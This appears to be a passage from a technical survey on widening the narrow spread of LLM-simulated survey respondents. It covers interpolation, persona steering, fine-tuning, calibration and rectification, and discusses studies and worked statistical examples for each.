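Interpolation can widen a generated sample if the endpoints are more spread out than the sample, and real people are the obvious choice of endpoints. In the second group of the two-group example, interpolating between pairs of real members gives a standard deviation of about 12.2, compared with 15 for real people and 5 for generated ones. About 20% of the interpolated members score above 70, compared with 25% of real people and 2% of generated ones.

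Someone who has real answers can instead draw from them at random with replacement, which loses almost no variance. Interpolation is only worth the lost variance if the real sample is so small that exact repeats cause problems, as they did for Chawla's decision trees. Pairing each generated answer with a real one for interpolation would give a standard deviation of about 9.1, compared with 11.2 from pooling equal numbers of both.

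Endpoints can also be chosen for being extreme. Among a thousand generated members of the second group, the lowest and highest scores would typically be about 44 and 76. Spreading new members evenly between these two gives a standard deviation of about 9, nearly twice that of the generated sample. However, this flat distribution depends on two outliers, which would differ in another sample. Randomly paired endpoints with uniform weights would need a standard deviation of about 18.4 to produce new members with a standard deviation of 15, so the endpoints would have to be more varied than real people.

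In the remaining case, real people occupy the gap between clusters. In the two-group example, 21% of real people score between 45 and 55, compared with 16% of the generated sample. Adding one point interpolated between the groups for every five or six generated ones would raise the generated share to 21%, but it would also lower the standard deviation of the whole sample from 11.2 to about 10.7.

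We need outside knowledge to tell whether a gap between data points is really empty or only missing from the data. *Exploring Empty Spaces* (Yeh, Ren et al., 2025) presents Amplio, a tool that leaves this judgment to its user. Amplio displays a collection of texts as a map of embeddings, in which users can look for empty areas. It offers three ways to suggest new texts for those areas, including interpolation, and the user decides which texts to keep. Eighteen professional red teamers, who write prompts to test whether a model behaves safely, used it to produce varied and relevant prompts. For a simulated survey, the equivalent check would be a real sample large enough to show whether anyone holds the opinions in between.

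### Recovering real people from interpolated data

Interpolating between real people's records creates a privacy problem, because the interpolated records can reveal the originals. *SMOTE and Mirrors* (Ganev, Nazari and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with two purely geometric attacks.

The first attack works on a file that contains both real and interpolated records. If the records consist of several continuous measurements, three real ones will almost never lie exactly on a straight line, so when three records do, the middle one must be synthetic. Removing these leaves only the real records. On eight standard datasets, the attack separated the two kinds of record without error.

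The second attack needs only the interpolated records. Three or more of them on a line reveal that the line joins two real records. SMOTE joins each real record to several neighbours, so the lines cross at real records. The attack accepts a crossing only if at least three lines meet there, and every record it reconstructed was real. On average, it recovered 85% of the real records in the rare class, and it recovered all of them when the common class was at least 20 times as large. In such datasets, SMOTE has to create many synthetic records from each real one, which makes the lines easier to find. The people most at risk are therefore those in the rarest groups, such as patients with an unusual disease.

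A common privacy check, which measures how far each synthetic record is from the nearest real one, missed the problem almost entirely. In *Balancing your dataset?*, a blog post about the work, Ganev still considers SMOTE fine for non-sensitive data or for internal experiments where privacy isn't a concern.

The proofs assume continuous values, but survey answers are usually whole numbers, and rounding an interpolated answer would move it off the line. Decoding an averaged embedding into text also fails to preserve the exact geometry. Bystroński and colleagues suggest that their interpolated texts could help protect privacy, but their experiments measured accuracy and did not include a privacy attack. A text that blends two patients' histories may still contain a detail that identifies one of them.

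## Interpolation between prompts and between personas

Averaging answers pulls a sample towards its centre. Researchers can instead interpolate between instructions, by describing two opposite kinds of person and having the model answer as somebody in between. Even if the model's answers vary little under each description, the whole sample can vary widely, because researchers can place different respondents at different points between the two.

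A researcher could write prompts that describe people between the extremes of a trait. *SAC* (2025), for example, grades the intensity of each personality trait from 1 to 5. But five traits with five levels each give 3,125 combinations, and finding the one that best fits a particular person would require trying many prompts. *Interpolative Decoding* (Yeh, Cadigan and colleagues, 2025) needs only two descriptions per trait.

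### Two prompts and one parameter

Their method works on the model's next-token probabilities:

1. Write a prompt for each end of a trait. For high honesty-humility, one of six traits in the HEXACO model of personality, the prompt includes the sentence "You are honest in your interactions."
2. Run the model twice, once with each prompt, on the same question and the same answer so far. This gives two sets of next-token probabilities, $P_A$ and $P_B$.
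3. Combine them using a parameter $\lambda$, draw one token and add it to the answer.
4. Repeat until the answer is complete.

Yeh and colleagues tried two ways of combining the probabilities. Mixture decoding takes a weighted average:

$$P'(t)=\frac{1}{Z}\left(\lambda P_A(t)+(1-\lambda)P_B(t)\right)$$

$Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, which they already do when $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. The other way is contrastive decoding, an older technique that researchers first used to improve generated text and later to expose social biases in models. It amplifies the difference between the two distributions:

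$$P'(t)=\operatorname{softmax}\left(P_A(t)+\lambda\left(P_A(t)-P_B(t)\right)\right)$$

The paper calls $P_A$ and $P_B$ distributions here too, but the formula makes sense only if they are log probabilities or similar scores. At $\lambda=0$, applying softmax to the probabilities themselves would make all tokens almost equally likely.

In the contrastive formula, prompt A has a weight of $1+\lambda$ and prompt B has a weight of $-\lambda$. So $\lambda=0$ gives prompt A alone and $\lambda=-1$ gives prompt B alone. Values between $-1$ and $0$ interpolate between the prompts, while values outside that range extrapolate.

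The two methods can give very different answers halfway between the prompts. Suppose the answer is a single token with three options.

| | Disagree | Neutral | Agree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low prompt | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| High prompt | 1% | 19% | 80% |
| Mixture, $\lambda=0.5$ | 40.5% | 19% | 40.5% |
| Contrastive, $\lambda=-0.5$ | 24% | 52% | 24% |

Mixture decoding is equivalent to choosing one of the two prompts at random before each token. It produces personas at both extremes, but no more moderates than either prompt does alone. Contrastive decoding between the two prompts favours tokens that are reasonably likely under both, so here it produces moderates.

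### Personality tests, money and a board game

Yeh and colleagues first tested their prompts on a questionnaire about the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Each prompt described a low, middle or high level of one trait and included sample answers about three of its six facets. The model then answered questions about the other three. The correlation between the intended level and the model's answers ranged from 0.69 for openness to 0.83 for conscientiousness and extraversion.

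Next, they interpolated between these prompts and neutral ones with irrelevant opinions, such as that pineapple belongs on pizza. The answers fitted the intended trait level better as $\lambda$ moved towards the personality prompt. The change was gradual with contrastive decoding, but mixture decoding tended to jump between extremes. The coin tosses may explain the jumps, because once the first few words commit the answer to one side, the model is likely to continue it the same way under either prompt.

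They therefore used contrastive decoding for the dictator game, in which a player divides $100 between themselves and a coworker. The endpoints were now the low and high ends of each of three HEXACO traits. The correlation between $\lambda$ and the amount given away was 0.74 for honesty-humility, 0.49 for agreeableness and −0.03 for emotionality, the same ranking as in studies of people.

We can learn little about people from the sizes of these correlations, because they depend on how widely the researchers spread $\lambda$, which ran from −30 to 30 in steps of 10. Only 0 is in the interpolating range, and it gives just the high prompt. All the other values exaggerate one extreme at the expense of the other. The experiment shows that a single parameter can push generosity up or down, but it didn't test any persona between the two descriptions. At least some of the variation at each value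 of $\lambda$ came from shuffling the sentences in the prompts, which doesn't correspond to any difference between people.

In the cooperative board game Pandemic, one prompt emphasised relations with the other player and the second emphasised tactics. As $\lambda$ moved towards tactics, the model became less likely to follow the other player's suggestion (a correlation of −0.82). In its reasons, it mentioned the other player less often and the most threatened city more often.

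Yeh and colleagues then tried to infer $\lambda$ from behaviour, a task they call twinning. They took 25 turns by one human player in five games of Pandemic and looked for the setting at which the model was most likely to make the same moves. A planning program proposed three or five sets of moves per turn, and a Gemma 3 model compared them in pairs. The table gives the perplexity of the player's real moves, which is lower when the model assigns them a higher probability.

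| | Tactical prompt only | Best interpolated or extrapolated setting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 12B, three options | 3.95 | 3.92 |
| Gemma 3 12B, five options | 5.00 | 4.84 |
| Gemma 3 4B, three options | 3.67 | 3.97 |
| Gemma 3 4B, five options | 5.31 | 4.93 |

The gains are tiny, and each is the best of eight settings on the same 25 turns. Guessing evenly among three or five options would give a perplexity of 3 or 5, provided the real move was always among them. The real move usually wasn't identified, with an average of between 0.80 and 1.00 missed moves, apparently per turn. Yeh and colleagues aimed only to show that the fit responds to $\lambda$, and they present the results as preliminary.

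They had more success with the model's own answers. A small neural network estimated $\lambda$ from responses to three economic games, with a mean squared error of 1.28 to 2.96 when $\lambda$ ranged from −10 to 2. Always guessing the middle of that range would give an error of about 13. It is still unknown whether such a network could place real people on the same scale.

### Trait directions inside the model

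With an open model, researchers can also change the activations, the lists of numbers that the network passes from layer to layer. If $h$ is the activation at some layer and $v$ is a direction associated with a trait, activation steering replaces $h$ with

$$h'=h+\alpha v$$

A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the trait and a negative one weakens it. In *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier to distinguish a model's activations on texts labelled high in a trait from those on texts labelled low, and used the classifier's weights as the direction $v$.

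For single traits, GPT-4's rating of the personality expressed in the model's short written answers rose steadily with $\alpha$. Controlling several traits at once is harder because adding the first direction changes the activations in later layers, so a second direction learned from unchanged activations may no longer match its trait.

Sequential adaptive steering solves this by learning the directions one after another. Each new classifier trains on a mixture of ordinary activations and activations already shifted by the earlier directions at random strengths, so the direction it learns has to work whatever the settings of the other traits. Hoppe and colleagues tested this on Llama 3 8B, aiming for high extraversion, high neuroticism and low agreeableness. Ratings run from 1 to 5, and high perplexity suggests incoherent text.

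| | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 9.95 |
| Directions learned separately | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.16 |
| Directions learned in sequence | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 | 14.54 |

Sequential training made a large difference, but this profile still raised perplexity by 46%, close to the 50% limit that Hoppe and colleagues use to set the safe range for each trait. They note that the safe strength of each trait falls as more traits are active. It may therefore be impossible to simulate a population in which people combine several strong traits. *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026) also found that the best strength differs considerably between traits, and that larger shifts often produce incoherent text.

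Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, found a more basic obstacle, which is that describing a character in the prompt can stop steering from working. They learned trait directions in Llama 3.3 70B from descriptions of 406 fictional characters, then gave the steered model ten statements about extraversion and had it choose the five that suited it best. With the best directions, steering reliably changed the choices, though in steps at unevenly spaced values of $\alpha$. When they added a description of an extraverted character to the prompt, steering had no effect at any strength.

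This is a serious problem for silicon samples, where every respondent has a description. If the persona overrides the steering, changing $\alpha$ won't make respondents with the same persona differ. Hoppe and colleagues didn't put a persona in the prompt, so their results don't show whether better directions would overcome the persona's effect.

### A curved path between two personas

Steering can also move from one complete persona to another. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the average activations for two personas, the obvious path between them is a straight line:

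$$v(t)=(1-t)x_1+t\,x_2$$

In *PersonaManifold*, Xu, Xu and Wu (2026) argue that the middle of a straight line between two personas may fall where no persona lies. They had three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answer 40 questions under each of about 2,000 personas, and represented each persona by the model's average activation under it, minus the activation without a persona. These points occupied a curved region with roughly 15 to 23 dimensions.

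To find a path that stays in this region, Xu and colleagues connect each persona to its nearest neighbours and look for the shortest route through the network. A step counts as shorter if it follows a direction in which nearby personas often differ. They then smooth the route, take points along it, and add these to the model's activations. They also rescale the points so that their lengths change evenly from one endpoint to the other, which offsets the shrinkage from averaging.

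One example interpolates between a paediatrician who avoids conflict and a combative trial lawyer. In the scenario, a colleague has criticised the person's work in front of others. Halfway along the straight line, the model answered that it would "both appreciate and challenge the criticism", taking two incompatible positions. Halfway along the curved path, it answered that it would calmly acknowledge the valid points and arrange a meeting to present its own evidence.

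For the 50 pairs of personas with the most strongly curved paths, average coherence at the midpoint was 0.43 on the straight line, 0.66 on the curve, and 0.72 at the endpoints. Three human judges rated the dialogues for naturalness from 1 to 5. Dialogues from the curved path scored 3.82 and those from the straight one 3.41, but the difference almost disappeared (3.72 and 3.65) for pairs with nearly straight paths.

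Coherence here is the average similarity between 20 responses from the same point. A persona that gave the same reply to everything would get a perfect score, so a high score could mean a consistent character or a monotonous one. The naturalness ratings are better evidence that the intermediate personas are believable. These personas still may not be representative of real people, because three quarters of the personas used came from a collection of synthetic descriptions and the rest were literary characters. The curved path therefore avoids regions where the model has no personas, even though some real people may belong there. It also tends to pass through crowded regions, so its intermediate points may resemble common personas more than unusual ones.

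### Choosing λ to match the human spread

Suppose a researcher wants to use one of these methods to correct the two-group example. Let $\lambda$ be the weight on the high prompt, from 0 to 1. The low prompt gives an average score of 0 and the high prompt an average of 100, and answers at any fixed $\lambda$ have a standard deviation of 5. If the average moves in a straight line between the endpoints, a respondent's score is

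$$Y=100\lambda+e$$

where $e$ is the leftover variation, with variance 25. Each respondent gets their own $\lambda$, so

$$\operatorname{E}[Y]=100\operatorname{E}[\lambda],\qquad \operatorname{Var}(Y)=100^2\operatorname{Var}(\lambda)+25$$

The first human group has a mean of 40 and a variance of 225. This requires $\lambda$ to have a mean of 0.4 and a variance of $(225-25)/10{,}000=0.02$. For a Beta($a,b$) distribution,

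$$\operatorname{E}[\lambda]=\frac{a}{a+b},\qquad \operatorname{Var}(\lambda)=\frac{ab}{(a+b)^2(a+b+1)}$$

Solving these gives $a=4.4$ and $b=6.6$. For the second group, the distribution is the mirror image, Beta(6.6, 4.4). Slightly more than a quarter of that group's members then score above 70, about the same share as in the human group. Other choices of $\lambda$ give the first group quite different spreads.

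| Distribution of $\lambda$ | Mean score | SD | Dispersion ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always 0.4 | 40 | 5.0 | 0.33 |
| Beta(4.4, 6.6) | 40 | 15.0 | 1 |
| Beta(2, 3) | 40 | 20.6 | 1.37 |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 50 | 29.3 | 1.95 |

The researcher can set the spread to almost anything, but nothing in the model indicates that 15 is right. That number came from the human sample, so reproducing it is no evidence that the model understands how people differ.

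The method would be more useful if human data on one subject could be used to set the spread of answers on another. Two projects already sample personality traits using published human data, although they don't interpolate. *Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents* (2026) draws each persona's Big Five scores from a joint normal distribution with human means, standard deviations and correlations. *Setoka* (2026) does much the same for its synthetic users and rejects any draw outside the valid range of scores. A researcher could also use published human data to choose the distribution of $\lambda$, then test whether answers to new questions vary as much as people's do.

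### When the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes that scores rise in a straight line with $\lambda$, but Frising and Balcells found that they change in steps. In the worst case, scores would jump from around 0 to around 100 at $\lambda=0.5$. About a quarter of the first group would then score near 100 and the rest near 0, giving a mean of about 25 and a standard deviation of about 43. *Fusian* (2026), which interpolates between small sets of extra weights saved during fine-tuning, found another irregularity. The strength of one trait fell from 61% to 51% between two early points in training, although more training was supposed to increase it.

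If the average score follows a smooth curve as the setting changes, it is easy to measure the average at several settings and choose the one that gives the desired average. *Persona Dosing* (2026) calibrates activation steering this way. If the answers jump from 0 to 100, however, no setting makes a typical respondent score 40.

The assumption of constant leftover spread depends on the decoding method. If both prompts produced normally distributed scores with the same standard deviation, contrastive decoding between them would keep that standard deviation and move the mean in a straight line, as the example requires. But a score of 40 is 8 standard deviations from the low prompt's average and 12 from the high prompt's, so the method would have to rely on the model's probabilities for answers it practically never gives. And if the scale ends at 0 and 100, the average can be exactly 0 only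 if every score is 0.

Mixture decoding does not produce intermediate answers when the answer is a single token. If the low prompt always scores 0 and the high prompt always scores 100, a respondent with $\lambda=0.4$ has a 40% chance of scoring 100 and a 60% chance of scoring 0. The sample then has a standard deviation of 49, and every distribution of $\lambda$ with a mean of 0.4 gives the same result. The average score still rises smoothly from 0 to 100 as $\lambda$ increases, so a smooth curve of averages is not evidence that any respondents score in the middle.

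### One trait and many questions

Even if interpolation works for one question, a single trait is a poor substitute for the many ways in which people differ. In the example, $\lambda$ accounts for 200 of the 225 units of variance within the group, or 89%. In the human answers that Suchecki and Florès studied, all 31 attributes together explained only 19% of the variance, so relying on $\lambda$ this heavily would repeat the error of giving one persona cue too much weight.

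Using the same $\lambda$ for all of a respondent's answers would also make those answers strongly correlated. If 15 questions all responded to $\lambda$ in this way, any two answers would have a correlation of 0.89. The participation ratio, which estimates the number of independent patterns, would be about 1.2. It was 9.67 for people and just over 5 for the two uncorrected models in the European study. The correction would fix the spread on every question but make the combinations of answers much less realistic. Drawing a new $\lambda$ for each question would instead leave a respondent's answers unrelated within the group.

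Bang and colleagues tested a similar idea using prompts. They gave each simulated voter a single ideology score on a continuous scale and compared this with their own method, which gives each voter fixed values and separate leanings on each issue. With the model Qwen, the single score reproduced the human correlations between questions as well as their method did only when the simulated voters' repeated answers were far less consistent than people's, and with Gemma it never reproduced them as well.

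Varying several traits would help, but their values need realistic correlations and their effects may interfere, as they did when Hoppe and colleagues learned the directions separately. The endpoints also have to be extreme, because interpolation can't go beyond them, but extreme descriptions tend to produce caricatures. A real person of middling honesty might be scrupulous about money and careless about small lies, and blending a very honest persona with a very dishonest one doesn't supply such details.

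Samples with a realistic distribution of scores could still have these faults. In *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), the model whose answers came closest to the human proportions on one personality questionnaire also contradicted itself more than any other model, though the contradictions were measured in a different sample. Its contradiction rate was 0.24, compared with 0.08 for people.

None of these interpolation and steering studies generated a population and compared its variance with that of a human sample. Yeh and colleagues compared the order of correlations with earlier research, Hoppe and colleagues measured how far trait scores moved, and Xu and colleagues measured coherence and naturalness. Frising and Balcells checked their characters' scores against 300,000 human responses, but only before steering. The scores fell within the human range, but those of a sample with little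 variance can too.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) come closest to a population test in *Parametric Social Identity Injection and Diversification in Public Opinion Simulation*. They add directions for demographic attributes to a model's activations, along with random noise meant to make members of the same group differ. The simulated distributions had a lower KL divergence from real World Values Survey answers than those from other methods, and the answers were more diverse. But the directions represent whole attributes, not points between two personas. The noise also changes at every token, so it doesn't give a respondent a character that stays stable from one answer to the next.

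## Fine-tuning, calibration and other ways to restore spread

Interpolation between prompts can produce almost any spread, but choosing the right amount requires human data. Researchers who have that data can also use it to correct the samples in other ways, some much simpler. These methods differ in how much data they need and in what they restore: the mean, the variance, the shape of the distribution, the links between a person's answers, or the match with particular individuals.

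### Stretching answers away from the group mean

The simplest correction needs only the human standard deviation of each group. Take the distance between a generated answer $y$ and the mean of its generated group, $m_s$, and multiply it by the ratio of the human standard deviation to the generated one:

$$y'=m_s+\frac{\sigma_h}{\sigma_s}(y-m_s)$$

In the two-group example the ratio is 15/5, or 3. The second group's mean is 60, so a generated score of 65 becomes 75. The mean stays at 60, the standard deviation rises to 15, and the share of scores above 70 rises from 2% to 25%, as among real people. Stretching works this well here because the invented answers follow a normal curve and have the right means. It would not correct a wrong mean.

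Stretching doesn't change the order of the answers within a group, so their correlation $r$ with the answers of matched real people stays the same. The errors grow, however. If the means are right, the average squared error for individuals changes from

$$\sigma_h^2+\sigma_s^2-2r\sigma_h\sigma_s\quad\text{to}\quad 2\sigma_h^2(1-r)$$

With $r=0.2$, stretching raises the mean squared error from 220 to 360. Predicting the group mean for everyone gives an error of 225. Stretching reduces the error only if $r$ is above 2/3. A perfect simulator also makes large errors about individuals, so this error matters only for predicting individuals.

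A more serious problem is that stretching triples every difference inside the group, including those that were already right. If women in the second group score 4 points higher than men in both samples, the gap in the stretched sample is 12 points. GPT-5-mini's answers in the European study reproduced real differences between profiles at about the right size, so stretching would exaggerate them. Adding random noise with a variance of 200 would give the same standard deviation as stretching and leave the gap at 4 points. But independent noise on every question would reduce a correlation of 0.8 between two answers in the group to about 0.09.

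Stretching can also push answers off the scale. Suppose 90% of a generated group answer 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 and the rest answer 5. The standard deviation of these answers is 0.3, while the human standard deviation is 1. Stretching the answers to match turns each 4 into 3.8 and each 5 into 7.1. Capping the 7.1s at 5 reduces the standard deviation to 0.37, and the sample still contains only two different answers.

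Quantile mapping avoids this by matching the share of people who gave each answer. It sorts the generated answers from lowest to highest, changes the lowest ones to the lowest human answer until that answer's share matches the human data, then moves on to the next. This corrects the mean, the variance and the shape of the distribution, and keeps every answer on the scale. But when 90% of the generated answers are the same, they can only be divided into 1s, 2s or 3s at random.

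Either correction is only as accurate as the human figures it uses. If answers are normally distributed, a pilot study of 30 people estimates the standard deviation to within about 25%, and one of 100 people to within about 14%.

### Reweighting and editing respondents

A researcher could also keep the generated answers and count some respondents more heavily than others. Tigre and Souto (2026), in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, explain when this can help. A synthetic panel may contain the wrong mix of people, or it may give the wrong answers for the right people. If $p_h(x)$ and $p_s(x)$ are the human and synthetic shares of profile $x$, and $\mu_h(x)$ and $\mu_s(x)$ the average answers, the difference between the overall averages is

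$$\sum_x\left[p_h(x)-p_s(x)\right]\mu_h(x)+\sum_x p_s(x)\left[\mu_h(x)-\mu_s(x)\right]$$

Reweighting the profiles can remove the first sum but not the second. It also can't correct too little variation among people with the same profile, because that too is a fault in the answers.

Weights that depend on the answers themselves can widen a sample, but they can't supply extreme answers it lacks. Raising the second group's standard deviation to 15 would require putting nearly all the weight on a handful of respondents at the two ends. Even then, the group would typically have nobody above 76, while 14% of the real group score above that.

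*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* therefore combines reweighting with editing. The human data are the sample sizes, means, standard deviations and effects that 63 psychology and management studies published. The starting material is a pool of answers that several LLMs gave in the same experiments. The procedure has three steps:

1. Reweight the pool to match the published figures as closely as possible, and turn the weights into whole numbers of respondents.
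2. Work out how many respondents should have each possible score to match the published mean and standard deviation. Then change as few of each respondent's answers as possible to give them their new score.
3. Adjust the respondents further, using each study's original analysis, until the differences between its experimental conditions also match.

The rebuilt samples matched the published effects almost exactly, with an average error of 0.012 in Cohen's $d$. However, many different samples can have the same mean and standard deviation. Published averages contain little information about which answers tend to occur together in the same person, so those correlations still come largely from the LLMs in the pool.

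### Fine-tuning on real answers

Fine-tuning changes the model itself instead of its output. *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2025) used human data from 929 American adults who had played a robber choosing between two beaches. A queen announced that she had put new security at one or both beaches, though she might be lying. Players estimated the chances that the security was at the first beach, the second or both, and then chose which beach to rob, if either. The game had eight versions, with different announcements and treasure values.

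GPT-4.1 gave only 19 different combinations of the three chances in 929 simulated games, compared with 340 among people. After fine-tuning on about 30 players of one version, it gave 244 or 374, depending on how the researchers picked the players. The Jensen–Shannon distance from the human answers fell by at least half in every fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning also made the model's behaviour more realistic. Among people who thought one particular beach was the most likely to have the new security, 24.7% robbed it anyway. The original model almost always robbed it, but after fine-tuning on a quarter of the players from all eight versions, it did so about 24% of the time.

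The relationships between variables were harder to restore. In the human data, 13 of the 22 regression coefficients were statistically significant. The best model, which had learned from about 120 players in four versions, reproduced 10 of the 13 with the right sign, but also made 3 of the other 9 significant. The model with 374 combinations, more than people gave, reproduced none of the 13. Its answers varied, but they weren't related to one another the way people's are. Wang and colleagues don't report how many coefficients the data from the 120 real players would have recovered without a model. Using that data alone is the obvious alternative for a researcher who has already paid for the pilot.

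Skobelev and colleagues explain why fine-tuning can make a model either too repetitive or too varied. If people give answer $i$ with probability $p_i$, two of them agree with probability $C(p)=\sum_i p_i^2$. A model's probabilities $q_i$ depend partly on which examples happened to be in its training data. Let $b_i$ be the difference between the average $q_i$ over many such training runs and $p_i$. Expanding the square gives

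$$\operatorname{E}[C(q)]-C(p)=\sum_i\operatorname{Var}(q_i)+\sum_i b_i^2+2\sum_i p_ib_i$$

The first two terms are never negative, so they can't make the model less repetitive. The third is negative if the model gives too little probability to common answers. The next table applies this to an opinion question on which people split 60%, 30% and 10%, which gives $C(p)=0.46$.

| Model's probabilities | Variance | Squared bias | Third term | $C(q)/C(p)$ |
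| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90%, 8%, 2% | 0 | 0.145 | 0.212 | 1.78 |
| One third each | 0 | 0.127 | −0.253 | 0.72 |
| The shares among 10 randomly chosen people | 0.054 | 0 | 0 | 1.12 |

The bottom row shows how a small dataset can cause repetition without any bias. Ten people will rarely divide exactly 6, 3 and 1, and a model that copies their shares is on average too concentrated. With 100 people the ratio would be 1.01.

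Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small models, with 2 to 4 billion parameters, on answers to three large surveys. Each example contained one person's demographic group, one question and one answer. Before training, three of the models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth was close to 1. Small training sets made the fourth model worse, raising its ratio to as much as 2.22. With more than roughly 3,000 examples, every model's ratio was within 10% of 1 on every survey. On programming problems, two models began too varied and two too repetitive, and all four moved towards the human level.

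A ratio of 1 doesn't guarantee that the distribution is right, since a model that reversed the shares to 10%, 30% and 60% would also have a ratio of 1. But training improved the distributions too. Typically, 32% to 76% of a model's answers would have had to change to match the human distribution before training, compared with 6% to 11% after training on all the data. The ratios also stayed close to 1 when Skobelev and colleagues compared the models with people whose answers they had not used in training.

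However, those people had answered the same questions, and the test examined each question separately, so it doesn't show whether a simulated person's answers are consistent with one another. Fine-tuning may also help with new questions. Skobelev and colleagues cite a study in which fine-tuning one model on 1,000 survey records made its overall results more realistic on surveys it had not been trained on.

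### Starting from a distribution or from real texts

Two other methods leave the model unchanged. In distribution-first simulation, Özkan uses Verbalized Sampling to ask the model once for the distribution of a whole population's answers, then assigns the answers to characters based on that distribution and each character's profile. The assignment needs no further requests to the model.

In tests against the answers of Turkish respondents to the World Values Survey, this corrected the lack of spread too strongly. The dispersion ratio rose from between 0.40 and 0.56 to between 1.26 and 1.37 in three families of models. Simply sharpening the distribution brought the ratio closer to 1 but also moved the mean, which made the overall fit worse. Özkan got a better result by narrowing the distribution with its mean held fixed. In general, the smallest change (in KL divergence) that gives a distribution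 $p(k)$ a chosen mean and variance has the form

$$p'(k)\propto p(k)\exp(ak+bk^2)$$

where $b$ is negative if the distribution has to become narrower, and $a$ keeps the mean in place. This brought the ratio down to 1.11 and improved the fit. But a researcher without human data wouldn't know that 1.3 was too wide.

The model may also be reproducing a distribution from its training data. Matching the official result of a past national election would have required moving only 5% of the votes in the model's answer, but that result was widely known before its training ended. Differences between subgroups were less reliable. An irrelevant change to the prompt moved the average opinion by 1.49 points on a ten-point scale, more than the 1.13 points for a relevant change.

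Bui, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture-of-Personas Language Models for Population Simulation*, add variety from real texts. Each prompt combines one of $K$ persona descriptions $g_k$ with one of $N$ real examples, such as a film review $y_j$ and the film $x_j$ it is about. A small network learns how often to use each persona ($\pi_k$) and each example with that persona ($\Omega_{kj}$), so the probability of a new review $y$ of film $x$ is

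$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\sum_{j=1}^{N}\Omega_{kj}\,p_{\mathrm{LM}}(y\mid g_k,x_j,y_j,x)$$

The network learns the weights that make the real reviews most probable, and it never uses a review to predict itself. Training doesn't require data on who wrote each review. The method takes a weighted average of probabilities, not texts. Each new review starts from one persona and one real example, which avoids the loss of variance that comes from blending two texts.

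On four collections of news articles and reviews, the distance between the embeddings of generated and real texts was 46% to 69% lower with the method tested by Bui and colleagues than with the best competing method. The improvement made less difference when the texts were used to train classifiers. A classifier trained on generated IMDB film reviews had an F1 score of 0.865, compared with 0.821 for the best competitor and 0.877 for real reviews. On restaurant reviews, the method's lead was only 0.867 to 0.864. The tests used texts rather than survey answers, so they don't show whether one simulated person would answer many questions realistically.

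### Correcting an average with 100 human answers

Someone who only needs an average can leave the generated answers as they are and correct the estimate, a method called rectification. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, have a model answer for $N$ people whose real answers are unknown and for $n$ people whose real answers $y_j$ they know. If $\hat y$ are the model's answers, the estimate is

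$$\hat\theta=\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat y_i+\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(y_j-\lambda\hat y_j\right)$$

The second term corrects the first for the model's error, measured on the people with known answers. The estimate is the average of the $n$ human answers when $\lambda=0$ and relies fully on the model when $\lambda=1$.

Krsteski and colleagues tested this on the number of calories people eat in a day and on two questions from Pew surveys, with $n=100$. Without correction, four ways of generating answers had average errors between 35% and 86%. With the best $\lambda$, the average errors were between 3% and 5%.

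Most of that improvement comes from the human answers. A random sample of 100 people already gives an unbiased average, so the model adds only precision. When $N$ is very large and the model's answers have a correlation of $\rho$ with the real ones, the best $\lambda$ multiplies the variance of the estimate by $1-\rho^2$. The estimate is then as precise as one from $100/(1-\rho^2)$ people without the model, which is 104 people for a correlation of 0.2 and 114 for 0.35. The largest gain Krsteski and colleagues found was 14%, and the four methods' average gains were between 1% and 7%. The best $\lambda$ averaged only 0.05 to 0.3, and setting it to 1 made the estimates less precise than the human answers alone.

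The lack of spread makes no difference to this calculation. Multiplying all the model's answers by 3 would divide the best $\lambda$ by 3 and leave the precision unchanged. The model's answers affect precision only through their correlation with real people's answers, which rescaling cannot improve.

Researchers can also use some of the human answers to fine-tune the model before the correction. With 1,000 human answers, the error was lowest when 200 were used for fine-tuning and 800 for the correction. But correcting the overall average can increase the error for a subgroup. In the calorie data, the error fell from 13.9% to 8.7% for men but rose from 4.6% to 7.3% for women.

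The human sample also has to be representative. In simulations of a related correction, Tigre and Souto made people's decision to respond depend on the answer they would have given. Intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time then did so at most 0.2% of the time. They advise against using the synthetic panel in such cases.

| Method | Human data needed | What it can correct | What can remain wrong |
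| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stretching | Standard deviation of each group | Variance | Mean, shape, links between answers |
| Quantile mapping | Shares of each answer | Mean, variance, shape | Links between answers |
| Reweighting and editing | Published means, standard deviations and effects | Mean, variance, effects | Most links between answers |
| Fine-tuning | From 30 people to thousands of answers | Mean, variance, shape | Some links between answers |
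| Distribution-first simulation | None, but needed to correct excess spread | Much of the variance and shape | Differences between subgroups |
| Mixture-of-Personas | Real texts, without their authors' details | Range of texts | Links between one person's answers |
| Rectification | About 100 answers to the same question | One average | The generated answers themselves |

None of these methods reliably reproduces individuals, and most say little about how one person's answers fit together.

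### The distance to the nearest generated respondent

Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, test whether generated respondents have realistic combinations of answers. They treat each person's answers to 100 questions as one point. The distance between two people is the average difference between their answers, with each question scaled to run from 0 to 1. For every real person $u$ in the human sample $H$, they find the distance $\delta(u;G)$ to the nearest respondent in the generated sample $G$, and the distance $\delta(u;H)$ to the nearest other real person. The respondent coverage gap compares the 95th percentiles of these distances:

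$$\mathrm{RCG}=\frac{P_{95}\left[\delta(u;G)\right]}{P_{95}\left[\delta(u;H)\right]}$$

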